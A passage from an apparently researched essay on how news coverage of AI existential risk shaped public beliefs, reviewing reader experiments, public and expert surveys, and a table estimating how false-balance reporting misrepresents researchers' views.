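A small test found little sign that a full article influences readers more than a sentence in a survey does. For the thesis *From Skynet to Siri*, Lucy Obozintsev edited a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions into four versions and gave them to 176 students in March 2018. The hopeful and worrying versions did not measurably change the students' opinions of AI. The only clear effect was that students who read about both the benefits and the dangers felt more hopeful and enthusiastic, which may be a coincidence because Obozintsev tested many outcomes. Another limitation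 is that the article was about privacy and employers, not human extinction. When she asked the students what AI brought to mind, however, some of their answers drew on killer robots and threatening computers from films.

### Stories about extinction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran a much larger set of experiments after ChatGPT had made AI a more familiar subject. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*. One group saw five stories about existential risk, another saw five about immediate harms such as bias, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none.

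People who saw the stories about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing that kind of harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the effect was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. Extinction stories can therefore slightly change what readers believe about AI, at least for a few minutes.

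Witnesses complained to the House of Lords that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from nearer problems. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of this in their experiments. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as though it were human, accepted this as evidence against distraction in individual readers. It added that governments and funders might still be distracted, and that researchers had not yet established what role human-like portrayals of AI play in misplaced fears.

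Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, from support for regulation to feelings about AI, but did not ask people what they thought experts believed. Everyone in the existential risk group saw only alarming stories, with no dismissals alongside them, so the study provides evidence about frightening coverage but very little about false balance.

### What the public believed

Surveys from the period show that the public was unsure about AI but not terrified of it. According to Bingaman and colleagues, three surveys from 2018 and 2019, including one by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, found that Americans considered AI both promising and potentially threatening. Men, younger people, graduates and Democrats were more positive than other groups.

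A British survey by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, published in 2019, found more anxiety. It examined eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents thought the benefits outweighed the concerns for only two of them, including the idea that AI could make life easier. About half of the respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter associated it mainly with robots. Newspapers may have encouraged that association, but films, toys and factories may have too.

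All these results describe what people thought of AI, not what they thought researchers believed. More recently, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academics who worked on AI to rate 71 statements about its future. The academics saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. This doesn't show that the public misjudged the experts, because the study didn't ask people what they thought experts believed. People may know that AI researchers are optimistic and not share their optimism.

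The same paper, written by people who study the subject, makes a clear mistake about expert opinion. It says that a third of the experts surveyed by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom considered the arrival of superintelligence bad or extremely bad. That third was the average probability the experts gave to such an outcome, not a share of the experts. Careful readers can evidently misunderstand what AI researchers think even without Terminator pictures.

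Researchers have also begun to study what people think of the arguments themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, taken before and after the event. Attendees said how great they thought the risk was, how confident they were, and how much priority reducing it deserved. The paper compares their estimates of the risk with those of AI researchers, but attendees were giving their own views, not guessing what researchers believed.

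Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two broad groups: one saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. This split gives some support to reporters who presented the debate as having two sides. But if the groups were about equal in size, the 78% must have included experts from both.

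Field also found that only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the researchers' name for the idea behind Russell's point about off switches. So even an accurate account of what AI experts thought would partly reflect the views of people who had never come across a central argument for the danger, at least by name.

### If readers inferred an even split

Someone who read a 2018 article quoting one person who warned about AI risk and one who dismissed it might conclude that AI researchers were evenly split. The 2016 survey gives a rough measure of how wrong that reader would be.

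| Question | What the reader infers | What the 2016 survey found | Reader's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem real? | 50% of researchers say yes | 89% | Understates concern by 39 points |
| How likely is an extremely bad outcome? | 50% on average, if the warner sounds certain of disaster and the dismisser certain of safety | Median of 5% | Overstates the danger researchers saw by 45 points |
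| Is work on it now at least as valuable as work on other AI problems? | 50% say yes | 36% | Overstates urgency by 14 points |

The reader is wrong all three times, but in different directions. The article makes researchers look more dismissive of the problem than they were, and more pessimistic about the outcome. A complaint that the press had exaggerated researchers' fears would be right about the outcome, but not about how seriously they took the problem.

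The size of the error also depends on details that an article might not make clear. On the second question, if the dismisser seems to mean zero, the reader's average is half the probability the warner seems to have in mind. Hawking said only that AI "could" end the human race. A reader who took that to mean a 10% chance would average the two views to 5% and match the survey by luck. On the third question, a stricter definition of urgency makes the error much larger. Only 8% of researchers thought that working on the problem was *more* valuable than working on other problems, so a reader who believed that half of them did would overestimate the share by 42 points.

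Some readers would infer that few researchers were worried, rather than that they were evenly split. Many articles set a celebrity against a researcher, and Popular Science told its readers outright that "genuine" AI researchers were not worried. A reader who believed this would think that almost no researchers considered the problem real, an underestimate of nearly 90 percentage points. The same reader would guess that researchers put the chance of disaster at about zero, which is only five points too low.

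The comparison also works only if readers and researchers have the same problem in mind. Respondents to the 2016 survey had just read Russell's explanation of misalignment. A reader whose article came with a Terminator picture and a headline about rebellion might believe that half of all researchers feared a robot uprising. The survey had no question about an uprising, so its results cannot show how far off this belief would be, but the reader would be wrong about what the warning was as well as how many people shared it.

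In the climate experiments, one statistic was enough to undo the effect of a balanced article. A reporter writing about AI would have needed at least three, one for each question. Readers would think researchers were alarmed if they learned only that most considered the problem real, or indifferent if they learned only that most gave other work higher priority.
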